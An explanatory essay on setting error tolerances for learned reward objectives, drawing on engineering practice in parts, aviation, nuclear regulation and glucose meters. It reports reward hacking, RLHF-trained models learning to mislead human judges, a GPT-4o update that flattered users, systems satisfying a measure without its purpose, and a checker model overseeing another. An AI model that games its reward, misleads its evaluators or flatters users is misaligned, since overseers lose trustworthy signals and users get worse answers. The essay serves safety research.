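# How wrong may a learned objective be before an AI system is released?

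## What a learned objective is and how it can be wrong

A *learned objective* is a scoring function that developers fit to data and then use to train an AI system or to select among its outputs. Companies often use one because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, whereas most people can compare two answers and pick the better one. A scoring function built from such choices is always somewhat wrong. Suppose a company must decide whether to release a chatbot trained this way, knowing from its own tests that the scoring function gives the worse answer the higher score in one pair out of ten.

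Engineers in older fields routinely make decisions like this, because no beam or sensor matches its drawing exactly. They set a *tolerance*, the largest error they will accept in a stated quantity under stated conditions. It is not obvious that "one pair in ten" could serve as a tolerance for the chatbot, or even that the order of pairs is the right quantity to measure. That depends on where the scores come from and how developers use them.

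### From ratings to scores

The most common learned objective for chatbots is a *reward model*, which gives each output a single score. A reward model that developers fit to comparisons between outputs also goes by the name *preference model*. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard way to make one. A rater reads a prompt with two answers and marks the better answer. Developers take a language model, attach a small extra layer so that it produces one number per answer, and adjust it until the numbers match the raters' choices as closely as possible. The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking items by paired comparison. If answer $i$ has score $r_i$ and answer $j$ has score $r_j$, the probability that a rater prefers $i$ is

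$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}$$

Suppose a half-trained reward model gives answer A a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.4. The formula turns the gap of 0.8 into a probability of 0.69 that a rater prefers A. The training penalty for this pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice. That is about 0.37 if the rater chose A (probability 0.69) and about 1.17 if the rater chose B (probability 0.31). Training lowers the average penalty over all the pairs, so a vote for A pushes A's score further above B's. At a gap of 2, the probability would be 0.88 and the penalty only 0.13.

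The formula uses only the gap between two answers' scores. Adding 100 to every score changes nothing, so a score has no meaning on its own. The gap reflects how reliably raters choose one answer over the other, not how much the choice matters. Two answers that differ by a misspelt word can have the same gap as two that differ by a lethal dose, if raters agree equally often about both pairs. A limit on scoring errors that counts every pair alike therefore also ignores how much each error matters.

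### From scores to behaviour

Developers mostly use the scores in one of two ways. In reinforcement learning, the system produces answers, the reward model scores them, and each training step makes the higher-scoring answers more probable. Developers usually subtract a penalty for straying from the model they started with, so that training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

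where $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the system in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model, and a larger $\beta$ means a tighter leash. The KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the probabilities of the system's outputs have drifted from those of the starting model, and it is zero when the two are identical. Most implementations still relied on this penalty in 2026, according to Lambert.

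The other way is *best-of-n*, which draws n outputs and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest, leaving the underlying model unchanged. Lambert notes that related techniques are often behind the "Pro" tiers of chat products, where the customer pays for extra computation per answer. Reinforcement learning and best-of-n both apply *optimisation pressure*, which is how far training or selection moves a system from its starting behaviour towards high-scoring outputs. This pressure rises with n in best-of-n and tends to rise over the course of training in reinforcement learning.

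For tasks with checkable answers, developers can replace the reward model with a *verifier*, a program or model that marks an output right or wrong. For code, the usual example is a set of software tests. These tests are not strictly a learned objective, because nobody fits them to data, but they fall short in a similar way. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, point out that checks on mathematical answers usually ignore intermediate steps and sometimes misread the answer, and that unit tests for code are never complete. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) explains that a verifier that compares answers with a key can fail because the key is wrong or because the program compares them incorrectly.

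Large developers now combine these signals. The published training recipe for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, ends with a stage that uses both verifiers for reasoning problems and reward models for general preferences. According to Lambert, some 2026 models merge nine or more separately trained specialists into a single system. A release decision will therefore seldom depend on one scoring function.

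The *proxy reward* is the score that developers use. The *true reward* is the score that the output deserves by the intended standard, and developers usually can't obtain it. What counts as true depends on the standard. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, allow passing a suite of unit tests to be the true reward, while Shang and colleagues treat the same kind of test as a proxy. Anyone who wants to limit a proxy's error first has to decide which standard applies.

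Take four answers to one prompt. The proxy rewards below come from a worked example in Lambert's textbook; the true rewards are hypothetical.

| Answer | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.2 |

*Ranking accuracy* is the share of compared outputs that a reward model puts in the right order. The proxy correctly orders five of the six pairs among the four answers, all but A and C, so its ranking accuracy is 83%. *Regret* is how much true reward is lost by optimising the proxy reward instead of the true one. Best-of-4 on the proxy picks A, which has a true reward of 0.4. Best-of-4 on the true reward would have picked C, which has 0.6, so the regret is 0.2. An answer drawn at random from the four would have had a true reward of 0.375 on average, so using a reward model with 83% ranking accuracy gained only 0.025 here.

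Imagine a different reward model that ranks A and C correctly but swaps B and D. Its ranking accuracy is also 83%, but its regret is zero. The company cannot decide whether to release the system from its figure of one pair in ten alone, because a mistake at the top of the ranking does far more harm than one at the bottom. Mistakes are also concentrated at the top. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) explains that as n grows, selection depends more and more on the very highest scores, where a reward model may systematically overrate answers.

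A system is *reward hacking* when it earns a high proxy reward without doing what its developers intended. Lambert gives the example of models that repeat rare fragments of text because a quirk of the reward model scores them highly. Long, confident answers that help nobody are a more ordinary case and are harder to spot.

### Four sources of error

Training a model on human feedback can make people worse at judging its answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports experiments in which people judged whether a language model's answers were correct, before and after the model went through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Their error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% on a question-answering task and from 31.3% to 45.7% on programming tasks, because the training had made wrong answers more convincing. When the experimenters trained against a correct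 reward instead, correctness improved, so the fault lay with the reward and not the training procedure. Models have changed a great deal since 2024, but the result still bears on tolerances, because a company that measures its raters' error rate before training may find a different rate afterwards.

Ratings can also diverge when nobody has made a mistake. In an example from the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one user wants a detailed answer and another finds the same answer too long. Expertise matters too. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that expert and crowd raters chose opposite winners on 9.2% of the items where each group agreed among itself. The Bradley-Terry formula doesn't represent these differences. If 60% of raters prefer A, the best-fitting gap is about 0.41, whether everyone finds A marginally better or a majority loves it and a large minority finds it useless.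 More ratings will make that estimate more precise, but the company still can't tell from them which situation it is in or whose preference the true reward should follow.

A reward model may also be unable to capture the pattern in the ratings, or it may fit accidents of the sample. Length is the best-studied case. Raters slightly prefer longer answers, and RLHF greatly amplifies that preference, according to research that *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews. The same review lists reward models that favour confident wording, agreement with the user, and even redundant whitespace. On the hard setting of RM-Bench, a test that sets style against quality, many reward models score close to chance, as *SteerRM* (2026) recounts. Two methods of removing the length bias lowered overall ranking accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters did want the longer answer.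 *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, warns that a reward model can have high accuracy on held-out comparisons and still fail systematically on one group of prompts or for a minority of raters.

The remaining source is the hardest to bound in advance, because it involves outputs unlike any that people rated. Developers typically fit the reward model to outputs of the starting model. Training then moves the system away from that model, so the reward model has to score outputs unlike those it was fitted to. This is *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations in which developers tested something and those in which it is used. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes the failure of RLHF under heavy optimisation to this shift. Its method refits the reward model at intervals during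 training, giving more weight to the rated outputs that the current system is more likely to produce, and this improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks.

Distribution shift does not always do damage. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) calibrated a reward on answers from four language models, froze it, and used it to train a fifth. Over 25,600 samples per run, the gap between reward and truth stayed flat, and the average reward never exceeded the fifth model's true accuracy. That model was small, and the experimenters could check the reward because the questions had an answer key. An open-ended chatbot has no answer key, so the company would have to pay people to rate new outputs during training.

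### What a limit could apply to

A limit could apply to the score function, such as a ranking accuracy of at least 95% on a fixed set of comparisons. It could apply to the trained system's behaviour, such as the share of test conversations in which the chatbot endorses a false medical claim. Or it could apply to the harm done in use, such as the number of users per million who are injured by following the chatbot's advice.

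The score function is the easiest of these to test, and developers can test it before they train anything, but it is only loosely connected to how the trained model behaves. Shang and colleagues proved, in a simplified mathematical setting, that some reward errors are harmless and others help. For example, scoring a mediocre answer too low can keep training from getting stuck on it. They also designed versions of ranking accuracy that account for how harmful each kind of error is. These typically predicted the trained model's quality better than plain ranking accuracy did, but the correlation was still sometimes weak. A strict minimum for ranking accuracy could therefore rule out a reward model that would have trained a good chatbot and allow one that would not.

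Behaviour is closer to what the company cares about, but a test of behaviour covers only what its designers thought to include. Lambert's lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* recounts that OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good before a 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter its users to an extreme degree. Harm is what ultimately matters, but it also depends on who uses the system, how many people use it, and what other safeguards are in place, so the same chatbot could meet a harm limit in one product and exceed it in another. The company can also count actual harm only after release, too late to inform the release decision.

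Three competing views on how to make that decision appear in the safety researcher Steven Byrnes's essay *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* and the discussion beneath it. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher whom Byrnes quotes, wants developers to write long specifications that state the required behaviours and "acceptable error tolerances" for each area of use. A second view, which draws on the work of the system-safety engineer Nancy Leveson, is that developers should set limits on the whole system by naming the outcomes to prevent and the conditions that make them possible, without specifying every detail of what the AI does. Byrnes thinks developers cannot yet trust any tolerance for AI that can act on its own at a human level, because nobody understands such systems well enough to predict their behaviour in situations that no safe test can reproduce.

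## How engineers decide how much error to accept

Achiam's proposal and Byrnes's doubts both concern how engineers decide how much error to accept, and engineers do this in several ways. They limit the size of a part, the load on a structure, the failure rate of a system, the risk to a person's life and the error of a measuring instrument. They need some knowledge before they can set any of these limits, and far more for some than for others.

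### Tolerances on parts

A drawing might give the thickness of a spacer as 10 mm, plus or minus 0.1 mm, so an inspector accepts anything from 9.9 to 10.1 mm. The designer gets the 0.1 mm by working backwards from the assembly the spacer goes into. Suppose five spacers sit side by side in a housing. In the worst case all five are 0.1 mm too thick, which makes the stack 0.5 mm too long. If the housing has 0.5 mm of spare room, any five spacers that pass inspection will fit.

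All five will rarely be at the limit together. A designer who can live with an occasional misfit adds the tolerances by root-sum-square instead:

$$T = \sqrt{t_1^2 + t_2^2 + t_3^2 + t_4^2 + t_5^2} = \sqrt{5 \times 0.1^2} \approx 0.22 \text{ mm}$$

The formula works because the variances of independent errors add. If the errors follow a bell curve and 0.1 mm is three standard deviations of one spacer's thickness, the standard deviation is 0.033 mm for a spacer and 0.075 mm for the stack. Then 99.7% of stacks come within 0.22 mm of the intended length. This saves money because a designer with 0.5 mm of room could loosen each spacer's tolerance from 0.1 to 0.22 mm and still expect 99.7% of stacks to fit.

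The saving disappears if the errors have a common cause. Suppose a worn tool makes every spacer about 0.05 mm too thick, with a standard deviation of only 0.017 mm. Almost all the spacers pass inspection, but the average stack is 0.25 mm too long, and about three-quarters of the stacks exceed the 0.22 mm limit. The worst-case limit of 0.5 mm still holds. A designer using that limit needs to know only the largest error in each part, but one using root-sum-square must also know where the errors come from. Errors in a reward model often share a source, such as raters' preference for long answers. Optimisation makes it even harder to assume the errors are independent, because it favours outputs whose errors all raise the score.

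In a stack, an error in one part changes the total length by the same amount. In other assemblies, the effect can be larger or smaller than the original error. A hinge that sits 0.1 mm out of place might shift the far edge of a door by 1 mm, so the designer multiplies the hinge's tolerance by ten before adding it to the others. The designer can work out that multiplier from the door's geometry, but developers have nothing as dependable for a reward model, where how much a wrongly ordered pair matters depends on its place in the ranking.

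### Safety factors and reliability targets

Designers can't know exactly how strong a structure is or what loads it will meet, so they make it stronger than they expect to be necessary. For large aircraft, they start from the limit load, the heaviest load they expect in service. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2010) requires them to multiply this by 1.5 to get the ultimate load, which the structure must carry for at least three seconds without failing. A wing with a limit load of 100 tonnes must withstand 150. The extra 50 tonnes are a *safety margin*, the distance kept between the allowed limit and the point where failure is expected. The rule's wording dates from 1970, and the section was still in place in July 2026, according to the eCFR, the code's continuously updated online edition.

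*System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on the safety of aircraft systems, describes factors like this 1.5 as an allowance for "any undefined or unforeseeable adverse conditions". The factor does not correspond to any stated probability that a wing will break. It is adequate only if the unknowns are modest, and would be little help if real loads could reach five times the expected load. The code therefore requires designers to check their load calculations against measurements in flight, unless they can show that their methods are reliable.

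Designers have to make a part stronger when they know less about it. The eCFR rules for smaller aeroplanes require a special factor of safety wherever a critical design value is uncertain, a part is likely to deteriorate before its normal replacement, or manufacture and inspection vary appreciably. Designers must account for the inspection method and the percentage of parts sampled when they choose this factor.

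Manufacturers can also test the margin directly. In 2006 Airbus bent the wings of an A380 on a test rig until one broke. It broke at about 1.45 times the limit load, slightly short of the required 1.5, so Airbus reinforced the wing. One such test covers many lighter loads, because a wing that carries 150 tonnes will also carry 100. Developers can't assume the same of a chatbot, which may answer a hard question well and an easy one badly.

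Building codes go further and tie their factors to a probability. EN 1990, the European standard that sets out the basis of structural design, uses a reliability index, $\beta$. In the simplest case, where strength and load both follow bell curves and are independent,

$$\beta = \frac{\mu_R - \mu_S}{\sqrt{\sigma_R^2 + \sigma_S^2}}, \qquad P(\text{failure}) = \Phi(-\beta)$$

Here $\mu_R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the strength, $\mu_S$ and $\sigma_S$ are those of the heaviest load over the period, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. The index is the number of standard deviations between the average case and failure. For an ordinary residential or office building, the target is 3.8 over 50 years, which corresponds to a failure probability of about 7 in 100,000. The target is 3.3 for farm buildings and 4.3 for structures such as grandstands,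 because more people would die if a grandstand collapsed.

A beam might have an average strength of 195 kilonewtons, with a standard deviation of 20. The heaviest load it will meet in 50 years might average 100 kilonewtons, with a standard deviation of 15. The difference between the averages is 95 and the combined standard deviation is 25, so dividing the first by the second gives a reliability index of 3.8. If the standard deviation of the load is really 20, the index falls to about 3.4 and the failure probability rises more than fivefold, to about 4 in 10,000. Engineers can set a target for this index because they have long records of wind and snow and many tests of steel and concrete. Even so, the failure probability depends on extreme cases that are rare in any record.

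Designers seldom calculate the index for an ordinary building. They multiply permanent loads by a recommended 1.35 and variable loads, such as crowds, by 1.5, and they assume materials are weaker than tests suggest. The code's committees choose these factors so that a typical design comes out near the target. EN 1990 also states that the index does not necessarily indicate how often buildings fail, since failures depend heavily on human error, which the factors leave out. The figure of 7 in 100,000 mainly serves to keep designs consistent with one another.

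### Failure rates graded by severity

Hydraulic and electronic systems fail at unpredictable moments, so aviation regulators limit how often they may fail. The limit gets stricter as the consequences get worse. These are the levels that the FAA uses for large aircraft:

| Severity of the failure | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |
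| Minor | Some discomfort, slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number of people other than the flight crew | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The figures are orders of magnitude. At the two strictest levels, a calculated result of up to three times the limit can still pass, because data on component failures are rarely precise.

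The figure of one in a billion goes back to the certification of Concorde. By the FAA's account, British regulators in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They estimated that failures in the design of aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of these, and concluded that such failures should cause fewer than one severe accident per 10 million hours. Adding up the risk from every hazard proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share of the limit, or one per billion hours. An aircraft with 1,000 such failure conditions, each exactly at its limit, would have a total rate of one per million hours, equal to the original estimate for all severe accidents.

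The FAA's well-known numerical safety standard was originally based on an accident record, a rough estimate and an assumption made for convenience. The FAA has kept it because aircraft designed to meet it, along with the agency's other rules, have proved acceptably safe in service. A new technology has no service record to justify a number in this way.

A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so engineers calculate the rate from the failure rates of parts instead of observing it. They often use a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of part failures that would make the system fail. Suppose an aircraft loses control only if two pumps fail in the same hour, and each fails once per 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once per 10 billion hours, well within the limit. But if 1% of pump failures come from contaminated fluid that disables both, the pumps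 fail together about once per 10 million hours, 100 times the permitted rate.

For this reason the FAA counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. The possible common causes it lists include fire, loss of power, a sensor that feeds several systems, and errors in requirements or design. The FAA also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however unlikely it is. It allows only very narrow exceptions, such as a failure that any knowledgeable person would agree could not happen.

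Undetected failures need separate treatment, because a backup may have been broken for weeks before anyone needs it. One accepted method keeps the probability that the backup has already failed at or below 1 in 1,000. If the backup fails once per 100,000 hours, checking it every 100 hours achieves this. The remaining equipment may then fail no more than once per million hours, since 1/1,000 × 1/1,000,000 is one in a billion per hour. If the remaining equipment is ten times less reliable, the crew or mechanics must check the backup every 10 hours. Engineers can trade reliability against inspection only because they know both failure rates.

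Aviation regulators rely on other evidence when they can't estimate a probability. The FAA does not consider it feasible to quantify flight crew errors, so manufacturers have to show by other means, such as simulator tests, that pilots will notice a warning and respond in time. The FAA also exempts some evacuation equipment from the probability rules, because too many factors can lead to an evacuation, and requires particular design features or demonstrations instead. Nobody can test every state of complex software, so manufacturers follow a development process whose rigour depends on how bad a malfunction would be. Even when a probability can be estimated, meeting the figure of one in a billion is not enough if experience suggests that the failure can happen.

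Aviation accidents also give engineers a reason to examine requirements as well as failure rates. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, the safety engineers Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) trace accidents of modern aircraft to faults in the safety requirements, and none to a failure to check that the system met them. Their example is the two fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in which flight-control software pushed the nose down after a fault in one sensor, a hazard the designers had not dealt with. Training treats a learned objective as the definition of good output, so the objective is more like a requirement than a component. Its errors are therefore of the kind that aviation has found hardest to control, and a failure-rate target for components would not cover them.

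### Bands of tolerable risk

Aircraft rules start from equipment failures, while British nuclear regulation also considers how likely a particular person is to die. *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft from the Office for Nuclear Regulation, repeats limits that Britain first published after a public inquiry into a new reactor. For a member of the public, a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. For workers, the upper figure is 1 in 1,000. A risk between the upper and lower figures is tolerable if the operator reduces it as far as is reasonably practicable.

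Risk thresholds are limits on the acceptable probability and severity of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how companies in many industries use them. A company estimates the risk before an important decision and compares the estimate with the threshold. If the risk is too high, the company adds safety measures and estimates again. The threshold can depend on who bears the risk. For example, oil and gas facilities in the United States face stricter thresholds near schools, hospitals and prisons.

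The duty in the middle band has no numerical threshold. As ONR explains in its guide to the duty, the law sets a goal and lets the operator choose how to meet it. Under British case law, an operator may refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose 500 people near a plant each face a risk of death of 1 in 100,000 a year for 40 years, giving 0.2 expected deaths. A filter that halves the risk would prevent 0.1 expected deaths. If the operator values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £200,000. A £300,000 filter would probably be required, because one and a half times the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate. A £20 million filter would not be required.

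That flexibility has an advantage over a single limit, because an operator that has met a single limit has no reason to improve further. It also makes the result depend on judgement, because somebody has to decide what value to put on preventing a death and how large a disproportion counts as gross. The numbers have no legal force. ONR uses them to decide where inspectors should concentrate. An old plant that exceeds the upper figure may keep running if its operator can show that no further improvement is practicable in the short term and has a plan to reduce the risk.

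The unit of a risk limit matters as much as the figure. Koessler and colleagues give the British limits as risks per plant-year, but ONR applies them to one person's risk per year. A person who lives beside two plants could bear twice as much risk under a limit per plant. A limit per person, however, doesn't cap total deaths. A risk of one in a million a year would still mean about 100 deaths a year among 100 million users. ONR therefore has an additional measure for accidents that would kill 100 people or more. Its upper level is 1 in 100,000 a year for a whole site, and its lower level is 1 in 10 million.

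To estimate such small risks, operators use probabilistic safety analysis, which combines the frequency of faults, the reliability of the safeguards and the consequences if they fail. The risk to someone outside the site also depends on the weather and where that person is. The operator sets out the results in a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Averages can hide short periods of high risk, so ONR does not let an operator justify a dangerous month just by averaging its risk over a quiet year. The FAA has a similar rule for failures that matter only during certain phases of a flight.

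Even these long-established figures are under review. In a March 2026 statement to Parliament, the UK government promised an independent expert panel on the tolerability framework, and ONR (2026) intends to update its own version once the panel reports. The draft already changes the lower levels for radiation dose. For people outside a site, inspectors would stop seeking improvements below 0.1 millisieverts a year in normal operation, five times the old figure of 0.02. ONR considered, among other factors, how accurately anyone can measure doses that small.

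### Limits on measuring instruments

A limit is useful only if engineers can tell whether a part meets it. Suppose a spacer's thickness has a tolerance of plus or minus 0.1 mm, and the gauge can be off by up to 0.05 mm. A spacer that measures 0.08 mm too thick could actually be anywhere from 0.03 mm too thick, which is within tolerance, to 0.13 mm, which is outside it. By the usual rule in manufacturing, set out in the car industry's manual on measurement systems, the gauge's own variation should be less than about 10% of the tolerance. Between 10% and 30%, a gauge may be acceptable for less important measurements, and above 30% it needs improvement.

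The spacer can be up to 0.1 mm too small or too large, so its tolerance is 0.2 mm wide. The gauge's variation, usually taken as six standard deviations, should therefore stay below a tenth of that, or 0.02 mm. Engineers estimate this variation by having several people measure the same parts several times, then separating the variation between one person's repeated readings from the variation between people. Because variances add, a gauge with a tenth of the spread of the parts it measures accounts for only about 1% of the variance in the readings.

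If a gauge can be wrong by 0.01 mm, some doubt remains about parts close to the 0.1 mm limit. A cautious inspector therefore accepts only parts that measure within 0.09 mm. This safety margin allows for measurement error, but the inspector will also reject some good parts.

Repeated measurements do not reveal an error that all of them share. If every ruler in a workshop is 1% short, the workers' measurements will agree closely and all be wrong, so the workshop also has to calibrate its rulers against a better reference. The same problem arises when developers check a reward model against human raters. If a company allows its reward model to misorder one pair in ten, the 9.2% disagreement that Jha found between expert and crowd raters could use up nearly the whole allowance. Under the rule for gauges, uncertainty about the right answer should affect no more than about one pair in 100, a tenth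 of the allowance.

Blood glucose meters show how to limit an instrument's error when some errors are much more dangerous than others. People with diabetes rely on these meters to decide whether to eat or inject insulin. The 2013 edition of the international standard ISO 15197 requires at least 95% of readings to be within 15 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) of a laboratory measurement when that measurement is below 100 mg/dL, and within 15% of it when it is 100 mg/dL or above.

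The standard also specifies how to test the meter. The manufacturer compares it with the laboratory method on blood from at least 100 people, using three lots of test strips, each of which must pass. The samples must include 5% at or below 50 mg/dL and another 5% above 400, so the accuracy figure applies to a known range of conditions, including the extremes where a mistake could be most harmful.

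Up to 5% of readings can still fall outside the limits, and how much this matters depends on which readings they are. Suppose a meter reads 50 mg/dL too high on two occasions. On the first, the true value is 50 and the meter shows 100, so the user sees a normal reading when their blood sugar is dangerously low and they need to eat at once. On the second, the true value is 300 and the meter shows 350, but the user needs insulin either way. Both readings fail the accuracy test and count equally in a simple count of failures.

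To distinguish such cases, ISO 15197 adds a requirement based on the consensus error grid, a chart with the true value on one axis and the meter's reading on the other. Researchers divided the chart into five zones based on 100 physicians' answers about how dangerous different combinations of the two values would be. Errors in zone A have no effect on what the patient does, and those in zone B change what the patient does but have little or no effect on the outcome. Errors in zone C are likely to affect the outcome, those in zone D pose a significant medical risk, and those in zone E could have dangerous consequences. At least 99% of readings must be in zones A and B. On the version for type 1 diabetes, the reading of 350 is in zone A and the reading of 100 is in zone C.

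Regulators can still disagree about the right limit. Under 2020 guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, 95% of readings from meters sold over the counter should be within 15% of the true value, and 99% within 20%, across the whole range. At a true value of 60 mg/dL, 15% is 9 mg/dL, while the ISO standard allows 15 mg/dL. The stricter rule matters most for low readings, where a falsely reassuring result could leave someone untreated.

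An error grid for a reward model would weight each pair of answers ranked in the wrong order by what happens when the system gives the worse one. The scores do not reflect what is at stake, so the weights would have to come from elsewhere. The physicians could supply them for glucose because a meter has one use and they knew what a patient would do with each reading, but a general chatbot's answers have no such fixed use.

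### What a limit needs

All five practices name a quantity, state the conditions in which the limit applies, connect an error to a failure, and include some way of checking. They differ in how they do it:

| Practice | Quantity | Conditions | Link from error to failure | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part tolerance | Length | A reference temperature, normally 20 °C | Geometry of the assembly | Measure the part |
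| Safety factor | Load | Loads expected in service | Structural analysis | Load the structure |
| Failure-rate target | Failures per flight hour | Approved flight conditions and maintenance | Fault tree | Component data, tests and service records |
| Tolerability band | Yearly risk of death to a person | Normal operation and faults at a site | Probabilistic safety analysis | Review of the safety case |
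| Instrument limit | Difference from a reference | A specified range of samples | Error grid or share of the tolerance | Compare with the reference |

Bloomfield and Rushby break traditional safety engineering into eight steps, and acceptable failure rates appear only in the fourth. In the first three, engineers describe the environment, state what the system must do in it, and look for ways the combination could cause harm. These steps come first because engineers can't set a limit for a hazard they haven't identified. In the last four, they check that the safety requirements cover those hazards, specify how the system will work, build and verify it, and argue in a safety case that the whole is good enough.

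Engineers also make the problem easier by restricting the conditions in which a system may operate. A nuclear plant has protection systems that act if pressure or temperature leaves a set range, so engineers do not need to sense every detail of what happens in the core. Carmakers define the roads and weather in which an automated car may drive itself. If engineers cannot fully trust a component, they can add another that checks it while the system runs. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend such checks for AI, but they point out that developers seldom understand how a learned system will behave in every circumstance, which makes the system hard to specify and verify.

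The company with the chatbot can measure ranking accuracy on comparisons that it kept out of training. It still needs to state which users, subjects and languages the figure covers, and it has no way to calculate a rate of bad advice or injury from an error rate of one pair in ten. Bloomfield and Rushby think much of this work must fall to the businesses that build products on general-purpose models, because a model's developer does not know where others will use it.

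## The case for written numerical tolerances

Joshua Achiam thinks AI developers should analyze hazards as other engineers do, and then set a limit on error. In a 2021 post quoted in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, he predicted that "we'll get there" if AI developers adopt the safety practices of other engineering professions. In the fuller version of the post given in *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis*, a critical review of his views, he asks developers to look for hazards, decide which matter most, and set out the analysis so that others can follow it. By 2022 he was picturing "hundreds of pages of documentation" on how a system should behave in each area of use and how much error is acceptable there.

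In April 2023 Achiam argued that companies will willingly hand decisions to AI systems because the market rewards them for it, so a safety plan that depends on AI never gaining power will fail. He therefore wanted developers to work through one area at a time, studying the actual decisions an AI system will make, such as financial decisions that could cause huge losses or decisions about how much computing power to devote to its own retraining. For each area they would build datasets and set limits on outcomes, then turn these into training objectives. A developer who did this would need separate data for the final test, because a system trained to meet a limit may learn to satisfy the measure without serving its purpose.

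The critic who compiled the review agrees that AI developers need ordinary safety practices but doubts that these will be enough, because the threats from AI are so different. Still, Achiam's document is more plausible than it may sound. One commenter on Byrnes's essay points out that much of the safety work on products like ChatGPT already consists of writing a giant specification, which grows as the models improve.

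### Why write down a number

People who write down a number have to agree on what they are counting. Suppose a company's staff agree that no more than 1 in 1,000 medical answers may be dangerously wrong. If a user asks 50 medical questions a year and the errors are independent, that user has about a 5% chance of getting at least one dangerous answer. Anyone who thought 1 in 1,000 was each user's yearly risk has accepted a risk nearly 50 times as high. The staff could not have discovered this misunderstanding from a rule that medical advice "must be safe".

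OpenAI had a similar experience with its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), staff often reached real consensus once they had written down the trade-offs precisely enough to make their disagreements concrete. They did this mostly in words, so this supports precision in general more than numerical tolerances in particular.

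The timing of a limit matters too, because by the planned release date a company has spent its budget and perhaps announced the product. If testers then find 14 dangerous answers in 100,000, somebody will argue that 14 is very few. Had the company set a limit of 10 six months earlier, the people who want to release would have to ask for a higher limit and explain why. The company could still raise the limit, but it would be harder to do so unnoticed. One commenter on Byrnes's essay expects competition to defeat any serious safety delay, and a company's own limit doesn't restrain a rival with a looser one. A limit also covers only what the company thought to measure. OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good before the 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users, so a strict limit on those evaluations would not have stopped it.

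Outsiders can audit a numerical limit more easily than a promise to take care. An auditor who knows the limit and the test procedure can draw new prompts, grade the answers and check whether the company's result can be reproduced.

Supporters can also point out that a first limit doesn't have to be right. Aviation regulators kept their rough early figure of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours because aircraft designed to meet it proved safe enough. A popular chatbot could supply evidence much faster. If it gives a million medical answers a day, an error that occurs once in 10,000 answers happens 100 times a day, so the company could soon learn whether its limit was too loose, provided it could find the errors. Learning this way requires that people survive the early mistakes and can correct them, and Byrnes is mainly worried about AI systems whose first serious failure could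 be irreversible.

### Very high reliability on small tasks

Another commenter on the essay is sceptical of Achiam's larger plan but defends a narrower plan to demand very high reliability on small, well-defined tasks. The commenter's example is a 99.99% success rate against certain kinds of hacks in a single pass of a language model. Similarly, car engineers do not solve every problem that cars cause for society, but making each car safe is still worthwhile.

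The difference between 99.9% and 99.99% reliability per step becomes large over a long task. If an AI agent takes 1,000 steps and each has an independent 99.9% chance of going right, the agent gets through all of them without an error only 37% of the time. At 99.99% per step, it does so 90% of the time.

Developers may not need to get all of this reliability from one model. A third commenter compares the problem to building reliable systems from unreliable components. Suppose a model takes a harmful action once in 1,000 attempts, and a second model checks each action and misses 1% of the harmful ones. Together they let through one harmful action in 100,000 attempts, if the second model catches the first one's mistakes as reliably as it catches others. That is a big assumption, because two models trained on similar data may share mistakes, just as two pumps may share contaminated fluid.

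High reliability is also expensive. A commenter who worked on large cloud systems recalls that beyond about 99.9%, each further step costs far more than the last. Engineers have to leave out features too complicated to prove correct, make changes more slowly and watch the system more closely. A company could hardly afford this for everything a chatbot does, but it might for a few tasks where mistakes are dangerous. Another commenter argues that narrow systems can also be very useful, such as an AI that writes checkable mathematical proofs or one that writes software inside a sealed-off computer.

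Byrnes accepts that language models could reach 99.99% on a specific task in a specific situation, but he doubts they would do as well in unfamiliar ones. A limit for a small task therefore has to describe the situation it covers.

### A specimen tolerance for medical questions

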